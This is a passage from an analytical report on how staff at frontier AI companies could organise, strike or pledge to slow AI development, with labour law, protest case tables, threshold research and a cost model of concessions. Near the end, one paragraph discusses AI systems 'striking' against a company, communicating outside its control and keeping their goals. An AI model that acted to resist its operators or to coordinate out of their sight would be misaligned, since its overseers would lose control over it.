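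The same line limits what a strike can demand. Companies must bargain with a recognised union over pay, hours and other conditions of employment, but *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981) lets them make basic decisions about the direction of the business alone and negotiate only over the effects on staff. Whether to train a larger model is almost certainly such a decision. A union could propose a six-month pause in training and the company could discuss it, but the union could not lawfully hold up an agreement over it. It could strike for guaranteed jobs, retraining and advance notice if the company automates research, and those demands might slow automation by making it more expensive.

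A company may not fire employees for striking lawfully, but if the dispute is over terms of employment, it may still hire permanent replacements and take the strikers back only as vacancies arise. This is less of a risk for researchers with scarce skills than for warehouse workers, because they are harder to replace. California law adds some protection by barring employers from controlling their employees' political activities, which may help someone who campaigns for an AI bill in their own time.

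### Pledges to strike or resign together

A conditional pledge, which binds only once enough colleagues have joined, would spare employees from choosing alone as Coxon did. The threat that OpenAI's staff made in November 2023 depended instead on what the board did. A pledge over AI risk would probably need both a minimum number of participants and a demand that the company could meet to avoid the stoppage.

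Under the pledge proposed on LessWrong in May 2026, people would stop work on capabilities for a set number of months. If they kept doing their other duties for pay, this would probably count as a partial strike, which US law does not protect, and the company could dismiss them. A full walkout to force a pause would avoid that problem, but it would still be an attempt to change the direction of the business. Either way, the participants' protection would have to come from how many they were and how hard they were to replace.

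Pledging to resign is legally simpler, since anyone may quit. But the threat gives employees leverage only until they carry it out. If the board refuses their demands, they must either back down or quit and lose their shares. OpenAI's staff could take that risk because Microsoft had offered them jobs. Researchers who want every frontier company to stop cannot go to a rival unless they are willing to do the same work there.

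Reaching the required number does not guarantee that people will act. The imaginary company of 1,000 employees earlier in the report shows how a strike could collapse. In version B, 600 people would take part if enough others did, and half of them need to see 250 colleagues acting. Suppose 300 of the 600, drawn evenly from every group, pledge to strike, but a fifth of them lose their nerve on the first morning. That leaves 240 strikers, so those who need to see 250 could drop out too.

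| What happens | People still on strike |
|---|---|
| Everyone who pledged is due to walk out | 300 |
| A fifth do not turn up | 240 |
| Those who needed to see 250 others go back | 120 |
| Those who needed to see 150 others go back | 60 |
| Those who needed to see 60 others go back | 54 |

A shortfall of 60 people thus ends with 54 on strike, which is Granovetter's cascade in reverse. The organisers could guard against this by setting the trigger far above the number that most participants need to see, at 450 for example, but then they might never reach it. They could also ask for something smaller first, such as a one-day stoppage, to find out how many people keep their word.

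A headcount also doesn't show which jobs the participants do. A pledge could set a separate minimum for each critical team, but the smaller the team, the easier it is for managers to guess who has joined.

Pledges that depend on what rivals do are even harder to keep. Irving argues that companies would struggle to keep a promise to pause only while others pause, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence of their competitors' behaviour and intentions. Employees would face the same problem with less information. If researchers at Anthropic stopped work and OpenAI then announced a pause, they could not tell whether OpenAI had halted its main training run or only a few experiments. They would disagree about whether to go back to work, even if they had agreed on a clear number for starting the strike.

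### Objections to organising

Unions exist mainly to improve their members' working lives, and members might put pay first. In *Unions for AI safety?*, another discussion among effective altruists, one commenter observes that workers often act over their own safety but much less often over harms to everyone, such as air pollution. Someone replying to the proposal that unions drive safety policy doubts that workers care about AI safety as much as their managers do. The July statement gives that doubt some support, since Amodei signed it and most of Anthropic's staff did not. Yet ordinary union aims can help safety indirectly. A contract that allows dismissal only for good cause would have forced OpenAI to justify the October dismissals to an arbitrator, and employees who are harder to dismiss can speak more freely.

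Equity makes employees less willing to act. The LessWrong discussion of unions calls it hard to imagine a large fraction of lab employees giving up unvested stock options. Thomas's promise to burn his shares for a 1% better chance of survival is sincere as far as anyone can tell, but no strike could guarantee that improvement. A striker would give up a known sum for an unknown and probably tiny change in the odds. Coxon gave up his first shares two months before he was due to receive them, which is a real sacrifice but a much smaller one than a colleague with several years of stock would face just before a public listing.

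Companies may also stop hiring people who seem likely to object. The commenter in *Unions for AI safety?* expects recruiters to filter out safety-minded applicants if such applicants gain a reputation for wanting to slow everything down. US law forbids an employer to reject someone for supporting a union, but a rejected applicant can rarely prove the reason, and no federal labour law protects a general belief that AI is dangerous. Tan's account of layoffs among AI ethics teams suggests that employers can filter out existing staff too. Researchers are scarce, though, and by Wang's account of her peers, a company that turned away everyone who worried about extinction would lose a good part of the field.

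A strike at one company would probably help its rivals, and it might do the most harm to a company whose management shares the strikers' concerns, because concerned employees gather at such companies. A far larger share of employees signed the July statement at Anthropic than at its rivals. If willingness to strike followed the same pattern, a walkout would slow the company with the most worried staff and barely affect the others. Someone who thinks all the companies are equally reckless can accept that, but someone who shares Alexander's view of Plan C would want action at several companies at once.

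Researchers who wait until every workforce is ready may lose their leverage in the meantime. Obsolete predicts that automation will take away researchers' leverage before other people's. If engineers walked out now, an AI system could already do part of their work, and each new model could do more of it.

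## What share of staff acted in each case, and what followed

About 5% of Google's staff signed the letter against Project Maven in 2018, and Google let the contract expire. About 5% of Google DeepMind's staff signed a letter against military customers in 2024, and Google granted none of their requests. The share of staff who acted is a poor guide to the result in the other cases too. How much the company stood to lose by agreeing is a better guide, though there are few cases and most are ones the press chose to cover.

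### The cases side by side

Each row of the table covers one company, so a letter open to staff at several companies can appear twice. The cost column describes what the employer stood to lose by agreeing to what staff asked for.

| Date | Action | People | Headcount | Share | Request | Cost of agreeing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2018 | Google engineers refuse to build the air gap | 9 | 85,050 | 0.01% | Drop a security feature | Weaker bids for Pentagon cloud work | Google postponed or narrowed it |
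| April to June 2018 | Google letter on Maven | over 4,600 | 85,050 | 5.4% | Cancel the contract, renounce warfare technology | A $15 million contract and possible later work | Contract expired; Google published AI Principles |
| Nov 2018 | Google walkout | about 20,000, including contractors | 85,050 | under 24% | Changes after sexual misconduct cases | No line of business | Google ended forced arbitration for full-time staff |
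| Nov 2023 | OpenAI letter on Altman | 747 | 770 | 97% | Reinstate Altman, replace the board | The directors' control of OpenAI | Altman returned; three directors left |
| May 2024 | DeepMind letter | nearly 200 | about 4,000 | 5% | Cut off military users | Military cloud customers | Nothing granted after three months |
| June 2024 | Right-to-warn letter, OpenAI | 4 current staff | at least 770 | at most 0.5% | Freedom to warn the public | Less control over leaks | No commitment to the requests |
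| Sept 2024 | Statement for SB 1047, OpenAI | 15 current staff | at least 770 | at most 2% | The governor's signature | Safety duties and liability | Newsom vetoed the bill |
| Feb 2026 | "We Will Not Be Divided", Google | 573 | nearly 200,000 | 0.3% | Refuse two military uses | Classified Pentagon work | Google signed in April |
| Feb 2026 | "We Will Not Be Divided", OpenAI | 93 | under 10,000 | at least 0.9% | Refuse two military uses | Classified Pentagon work | OpenAI signed, then tightened the wording |
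| April 2026 | Google letter on classified work | about 1,000 | nearly 200,000 | 0.5% | Refuse all classified work | Classified Pentagon work | Google signed |
| May to June 2026 | OpenAI staff object to Leading the Future | no count | about 7,000 | unknown | Distance OpenAI from the fund | Nothing for the company | Brockman said he had no plans to give more |
| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier", Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | Government tools for slowing AI | Nothing immediate | Anthropic endorsed it; Washington did not act |
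| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier", OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | Government tools for slowing AI | Nothing immediate | OpenAI endorsed it; Washington did not act |

The successful actions did not all involve a larger share of staff than the failed ones. Nine engineers delayed or shrank a feature that Google wanted, while 200 DeepMind employees and later 1,000 Google employees could not stop a sale. Companies mostly gave way when they had little to lose, either because the contract was small and nearly over or because the change was to a legal procedure. OpenAI's directors were the exception, giving up control of the company when they faced losing almost all of its staff.

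### Five per cent of what

The 5% figure for Maven is a share of everyone at Alphabet, including advertising sales staff and data-centre technicians, while the 5% figure for 2024 is a share of one research division. For the 2024 letter, the table below uses Lee's (2026) figure of about 187,000 for Google's workforce in mid-2025. The last row is invented, because nobody has published the number of researchers among the signers.

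| Group counted | Signers | People in the group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Google | 200 | 187,000 | 0.1% |
| DeepMind only | 200 | 4,000 | 5% |
| DeepMind researchers only (invented) | 150 | 1,500 | 10% |

The share of the whole company that signed the Maven letter was about 50 times the share that signed the DeepMind one. The right denominator depends on how the protest is meant to work. If staff hope to stop a project by withholding their labour, only the people who can do that work should be counted. If they hope to embarrass the company, the number of signers matters more than any share, since 4,600 names make a better news story than 200.

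The protests differed in other ways too. The Maven letter was public, went to the chief executive and concerned one small contract. The DeepMind letter stayed private for three months, and its signers made no threats and objected to a whole class of cloud customers. Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered most, but the secrecy is a strong candidate, because an employer that faces neither publicity nor a threat loses little by waiting.

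Feeling may be stronger in one department than the company-wide share suggests. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) described the April signers as hundreds of AI researchers. If half of the eventual 1,000 signers worked at DeepMind, which had about 10,000 staff by the LinkedIn count, they made up 5% of that division. Google still signed the contract.

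Headcounts also change for reasons unrelated to dissent. Epoch AI, a research group, found that sales and related jobs rose within a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's vacancies and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. If 300 researchers signed a letter at a company of 5,000, they would be 6% of staff. If the company then hired 2,500 salespeople, the same 300 would be 4%, although the company would need them as much as before.

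The count of signers can also be unreliable. Lee reported that "We Will Not Be Divided" was open to current and former employees, while Engadget described all the signers as current staff. If Lee is right, the share of current staff who signed was lower in each case than the table shows.

In a union ballot, the share of staff in support has legal force. On 12 November 2026 the two unions at DeepMind asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that rules on union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a vote. The company would have to respect the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The number of staff used to calculate the share is uncertain. Bot Mutiny, citing WIRED, gives about 1,000 staff in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn gives 1,200.

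### The 25% experiment

People who want a target for employee organising often quote 25%. The number comes from an experiment reported in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, players met a random partner from their group, and both typed a name for a face in a picture. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. They could see only their partner's choice and did not know how big the group was.

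Every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then introduced confederates, who kept using a different name whatever their partners did. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, the old name remained dominant, and on average only 6% of the other players were using the new one by the final round. In the five groups where confederates made up between 25% and 31%, most players switched. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group. In one pair of groups, the minority failed in one and succeeded in the other, which had one more confederate.

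A rough calculation shows why such a small difference can matter. Suppose players use the name they have heard most often from their last 12 partners, a memory length within the range the researchers estimated. While everyone except the confederates still uses the old name, a player must have heard the new name from at least seven of those partners to switch. The chance of that is about 0.5% if confederates are 21% of the group, and about 1.4% if they are 25%. Each player who switches makes the next switch more likely, so the larger minority can gain players faster than it loses them.

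Centola and colleagues do not expect the 25% tipping point to be universal. In their model, it rises if people remember more of their past encounters, but stays well below half. Earlier simulations had put it at 10%, and studies of women in corporate leadership had suggested 30% or 40%.

The experiment had no employer, so it cannot show when one will give way. The players did not care which name won and lost nothing by switching once enough partners had switched, whereas Google's executives lose something if they cancel a contract, even if a quarter of the staff want them to. The closest parallel at a company is a custom among colleagues, such as asking what a customer will do with a system before agreeing to build it. A determined quarter of a team might make that normal. The share needed in an office could be higher, though, because asking can annoy a manager, and the players risked only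 the payoff of a round.

The table does not support a 25% rule either. Only OpenAI's staff in 2023 clearly passed that level, and the Maven signers succeeded with about 5% of Google's staff.

### The 3.5% rule

The other popular number, 3.5%, comes from research on revolutions. Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, proposed in 2013 that no government had survived once 3.5% of its population joined a protest at its peak. According to Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, the original data covered 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. The percentage counts only the people at the largest single event, not everyone who took part over the years.

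Chenoweth (2020), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, has since said that the figure describes past movements and is not a prescription. Bahrain's uprising of 2011 to 2014 failed decisively even though more than 6% of the population had joined it at its peak, and most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%. Reaching 3.5% is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for success, although larger movements tend to do better. Chenoweth also points out that the movements in the data were not aiming for 3.5%. A campaign that gathers a crowd just to reach the number may lack the organisation that earlier movements needed to attract so many people.

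The past may also be a poor guide to the present. Harvard's Ash Center reports that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have failed since 2010. *Only a moment in time* (Dahl et al., 2026) found that the effect of mass mobilisation on transitions to democracy has varied over time, which challenges any fixed threshold.

There is no reason to expect the 3.5% rule to work for both governments and employers. The Maven letter fits the rule, because 3.5% of Alphabet's staff had signed it when it became public and Google gave way two months later. But the DeepMind letter passed that share and failed. A company can dismiss its staff and recruit others, which a government cannot do with its citizens. Marching against a dictator also takes more commitment than signing a letter anonymously.

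One part of Chenoweth's explanation does apply to OpenAI. Large protests can succeed because officials and soldiers change sides, and Murati and Sutskever, two of the company's most senior people, did something similar when they signed the staff letter in 2023.

### When a company gives way

A simple condition captures the concession threshold better than a percentage does. Let p be the probability, as executives see it, that staff will carry out their threat. Let L be the company's loss if they do, and C the cost of conceding. The company should concede when

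p × L > C.

Dividing both sides by L gives the break-even probability, C/L. If conceding would cost $10 million and a walkout would cost $100 million, executives should concede once they think the chance of a walkout is above 10%. One DeepMind researcher made a similar point to Nolan, saying that employees' leverage had never been very direct and came from pointing out a problem and making it too costly for the company to carry on.

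The share of staff who sign matters only if it changes p or L, because it is not itself in the condition. At OpenAI in 2023, jobs at Microsoft made p high, and so many staff signed that L was almost the whole company. At DeepMind in 2024, the signers threatened nothing, so p was close to zero and a larger share would not have helped much by itself.

Workers can have little leverage even when many of them strike. The New York Times Tech Guild, a union of the newspaper's technology staff, held a well-organised strike on Election Day that failed to disrupt operations, according to Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026). Software can keep running for a while after workers walk out, whereas a factory stops. Organisers interviewed by Jacobin say that technology workers often do not know where their leverage lies.

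C includes more than lost revenue, because an employer that gives way once may expect more demands and may also have promised a customer not to give way. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, reports that technology companies have started to write clauses that prevent a contract from being cancelled because of pressure from workers. Such a clause raises C before any protest begins. The government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 also raised C for Google and OpenAI.

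The condition is limited because executives can misjudge all three quantities, and some have moral views or want to be liked, motives that are hard to express in dollars. It also assumes that the harm lies in the future. If a protest is already widely covered in the news, as the Maven protest was, the company is suffering part of the loss, and executives need to judge only whether conceding would end it.

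### Forty researchers and 400 other signers

At a hypothetical company of 8,000 people, 440 want the company to cancel a military contract. Forty of them are researchers who train its next model, and the other 400 do other jobs. Cancelling would cost the company $60 million in profit.

Replacing each of the 400 would cost $200,000 in recruitment and lost work, or $80 million in all. Hiring substitutes for the 40 would cost an extra $5 million each, or $200 million. Their absence would also delay the model by two months, which at $150 million a month would cost another $300 million and bring the total for the 40 to $500 million. Executives think there is a 10% chance that the 400 would leave and a 20% chance that the 40 would.

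| | 400 other signers | 40 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of staff | 5% | 0.5% |
| Loss if they leave | $80 million | $500 million |
| Chance that they leave | 10% | 20% |
| Expected loss | $8 million | $100 million |
| Break-even probability | 75% | 12% |

The company should refuse the 400 and give way to the 40. These amounts are invented, but a gap of this kind is plausible. Fortune (2025) reported that some top researchers at OpenAI could earn more than $10 million a year. Google DeepMind was reportedly using non-compete agreements to keep some researchers away from rivals for six to twelve months while paying their normal salaries. An employer that pays researchers not to work for up to a year must think they would do it considerable harm at a competitor. The agreements also make a threat to resign less credible, because the researcher would lose up to a year in a fast-moving field.

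The 400 can still decide the outcome. Suppose that without their support the researchers would feel isolated, and executives would see a 10% chance of the researchers leaving. The expected loss would be $50 million, and the company would keep the contract. If the 400 signatures raise that chance to 20%, the expected loss doubles to $100 million and the company drops the contract, although it had little to fear from the 400 themselves. This is the best argument for collecting signatures widely even when a few people hold most of the leverage.

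Management has cheaper options than cancelling the contract, which would cost $60 million. It could offer each of the 40 employees a $1 million bonus to stay. If the bonuses cut the chance of a walkout from 20% to 2%, the company would pay $40 million in bonuses and face an expected loss of $10 million, for a total of $50 million. Bonuses would work less well on people with a moral objection. If the chance fell only to 10%, the total would be $90 million and cancelling would be cheaper.

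By the same logic, a company gains from a partial concession if the expected loss it avoids is greater than what it gives up, so it will look for the smallest change that persuades enough people to drop the threat. Google promised guidelines before it promised to let Maven expire, and OpenAI rewrote its Pentagon contract instead of cancelling it. Employees who settle for the first offer may therefore get much less than they could have won.

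### What the record leaves out

The table is a biased sample because it depends on which cases became public. The DeepMind letter would be missing if nobody had told TIME about it. Employees who gather a few signatures and give up rarely make the news, so the true success rate of staff protest is probably lower than the rate in the table. Quiet successes are also missing, because a manager who drops a plan after two engineers object has no reason to announce it. The press mostly reports open conflicts at famous companies, which may not be where employees have the most influence.

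It is also hard to tell whether employees caused a change. Newspapers, investors, attorneys general and rivals were all pressing for the same change in one case or another, and companies sometimes concede what they already wanted to. Crediting every change to the employees who asked for it would therefore exaggerate their power. But executives who fear encouraging more protests will prefer to give another reason, so relying on their explanations could understate it.

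Executives' signatures distort the counts mainly by encouraging others to sign. Removing the senior executives from "Pacing the Frontier" would hardly change the total, but Anthropic's 9.8% is still not comparable with a 9.8% share on a letter that the chief executive opposed. The 97% at OpenAI has the same problem, because most of the leadership sided with the staff.

Larger datasets avoid some of these problems. Abdalla searched US newspapers from the 1980s to March 2025 for stories about workers at Google and Microsoft. Of the 11,859 articles found, 154 were relevant, and these described 153 actions. Anonymous leaks made up 22% of the actions, passive internal protests such as petitions another 22%, and lawsuits 16%. Reported activity peaked in the late 2010s and then declined. Abdalla cannot tell how much of the decline reflects a crackdown by employers and how much reflects editors'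 choices about what to cover.

These protests often had more ordinary causes than the ones in the table. Pay, benefits, employment status and similar concerns accounted for 28% of the actions, diversity or identity for 16%, and anti-war and pro-Palestinian causes together for 14%. So the best-known disputes at AI companies are unusual even among protests in the technology industry.

These counts classify actions by date, type and cause, so they cannot show what share of staff must act to make a company give way. Abdalla also asked current and recent employees who had taken part in protests to rank 37 tactics by risk and impact. Their rankings were highly consistent, but only five people completed a full set, and they judged impact from experience rather than measuring it. Abdalla believes successes have become rarer since Maven because companies retaliate more and write stronger contracts.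 The table is consistent with that view, but the later protesters also made demands that would have cost companies more.

To estimate a concession threshold properly, a researcher would need a list of demands that was compiled before anyone knew the outcomes and that included the demands that failed. It would also need to record how many people in each job took part and what the company would have given up by agreeing. Companies hold most of this information and have little reason to share it, but organisers could at least publish the letters that failed.

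### Automated research and staff leverage

In the concession condition, automation should reduce L, because a strike by engineers does less harm if AI systems can do their work during the stoppage. By June 2026 Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code.

DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they wanted to form a union now, before companies could claim that automation had made researchers replaceable too. One of them had said in May that a recognised union would probably seek some assurance about layoffs that automation makes possible, according to WIRED's *Google DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Over Military AI Deals*. In the Jacobin interview, the organiser Clarissa Redwine said that organising in the technology industry had perhaps reached its lowest point in 2024 and early 2025, and that AI was now behind most of the new activity. Automation may therefore weaken workers'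 bargaining position while giving more of them a reason to organise.

So far, researchers at the frontier companies do not seem to have lost much leverage. Steinhorn reported in December that keeping staff was a major concern for DeepMind's human resources team. Sofia Liguori, who resigned from DeepMind in October, argued that systems such as Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT need constant maintenance and that their makers could not withstand a strike. Both accounts come from people who favour the union. Still, an employer that believed AI could soon replace its researchers would have less reason to worry about losing them.

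Automation can increase the leverage of the people who remain. Suppose 20 researchers can use AI systems to build a model that once took 100. If ten people leave, the company now loses half of those who understand how the work fits together, rather than a tenth of the team. The smaller group can also agree on a plan more easily, though managers can more easily identify its members and pay them to stay. The 80 who lost their jobs would have lost their leverage long before the remaining 20, who would keep theirs until AI systems could do the remaining tasks. It might then disappear quickly.

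AI systems that replace researchers would not have the researchers' bargaining power. Bayesian Investor's *Should You Honor an AI's Picket Line?* (2026) concludes that AIs that matter as much as human workers would still find it much harder to put pressure on a company, because the company could restore an uncooperative system from a backup. Separate copies also have few ways to communicate outside the company's control, and little ability to make sure that their goals persist. They would probably need human supporters, for example to organise a boycott. A company that automated its research would therefore remove one of the few internal checks on its executives, unless it deliberately created another.

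No study has yet measured how automation affects employees' leverage, and the evidence from 2026 is mostly what workers expect. A company that expects this leverage to fall can stall, or concede now and reverse the decision later, as Google did with its pledge on weapons. Employees who expect the same have reason to seek a collective agreement or a law while they can still threaten a costly stoppage, because either could remain in force after they lose that power.
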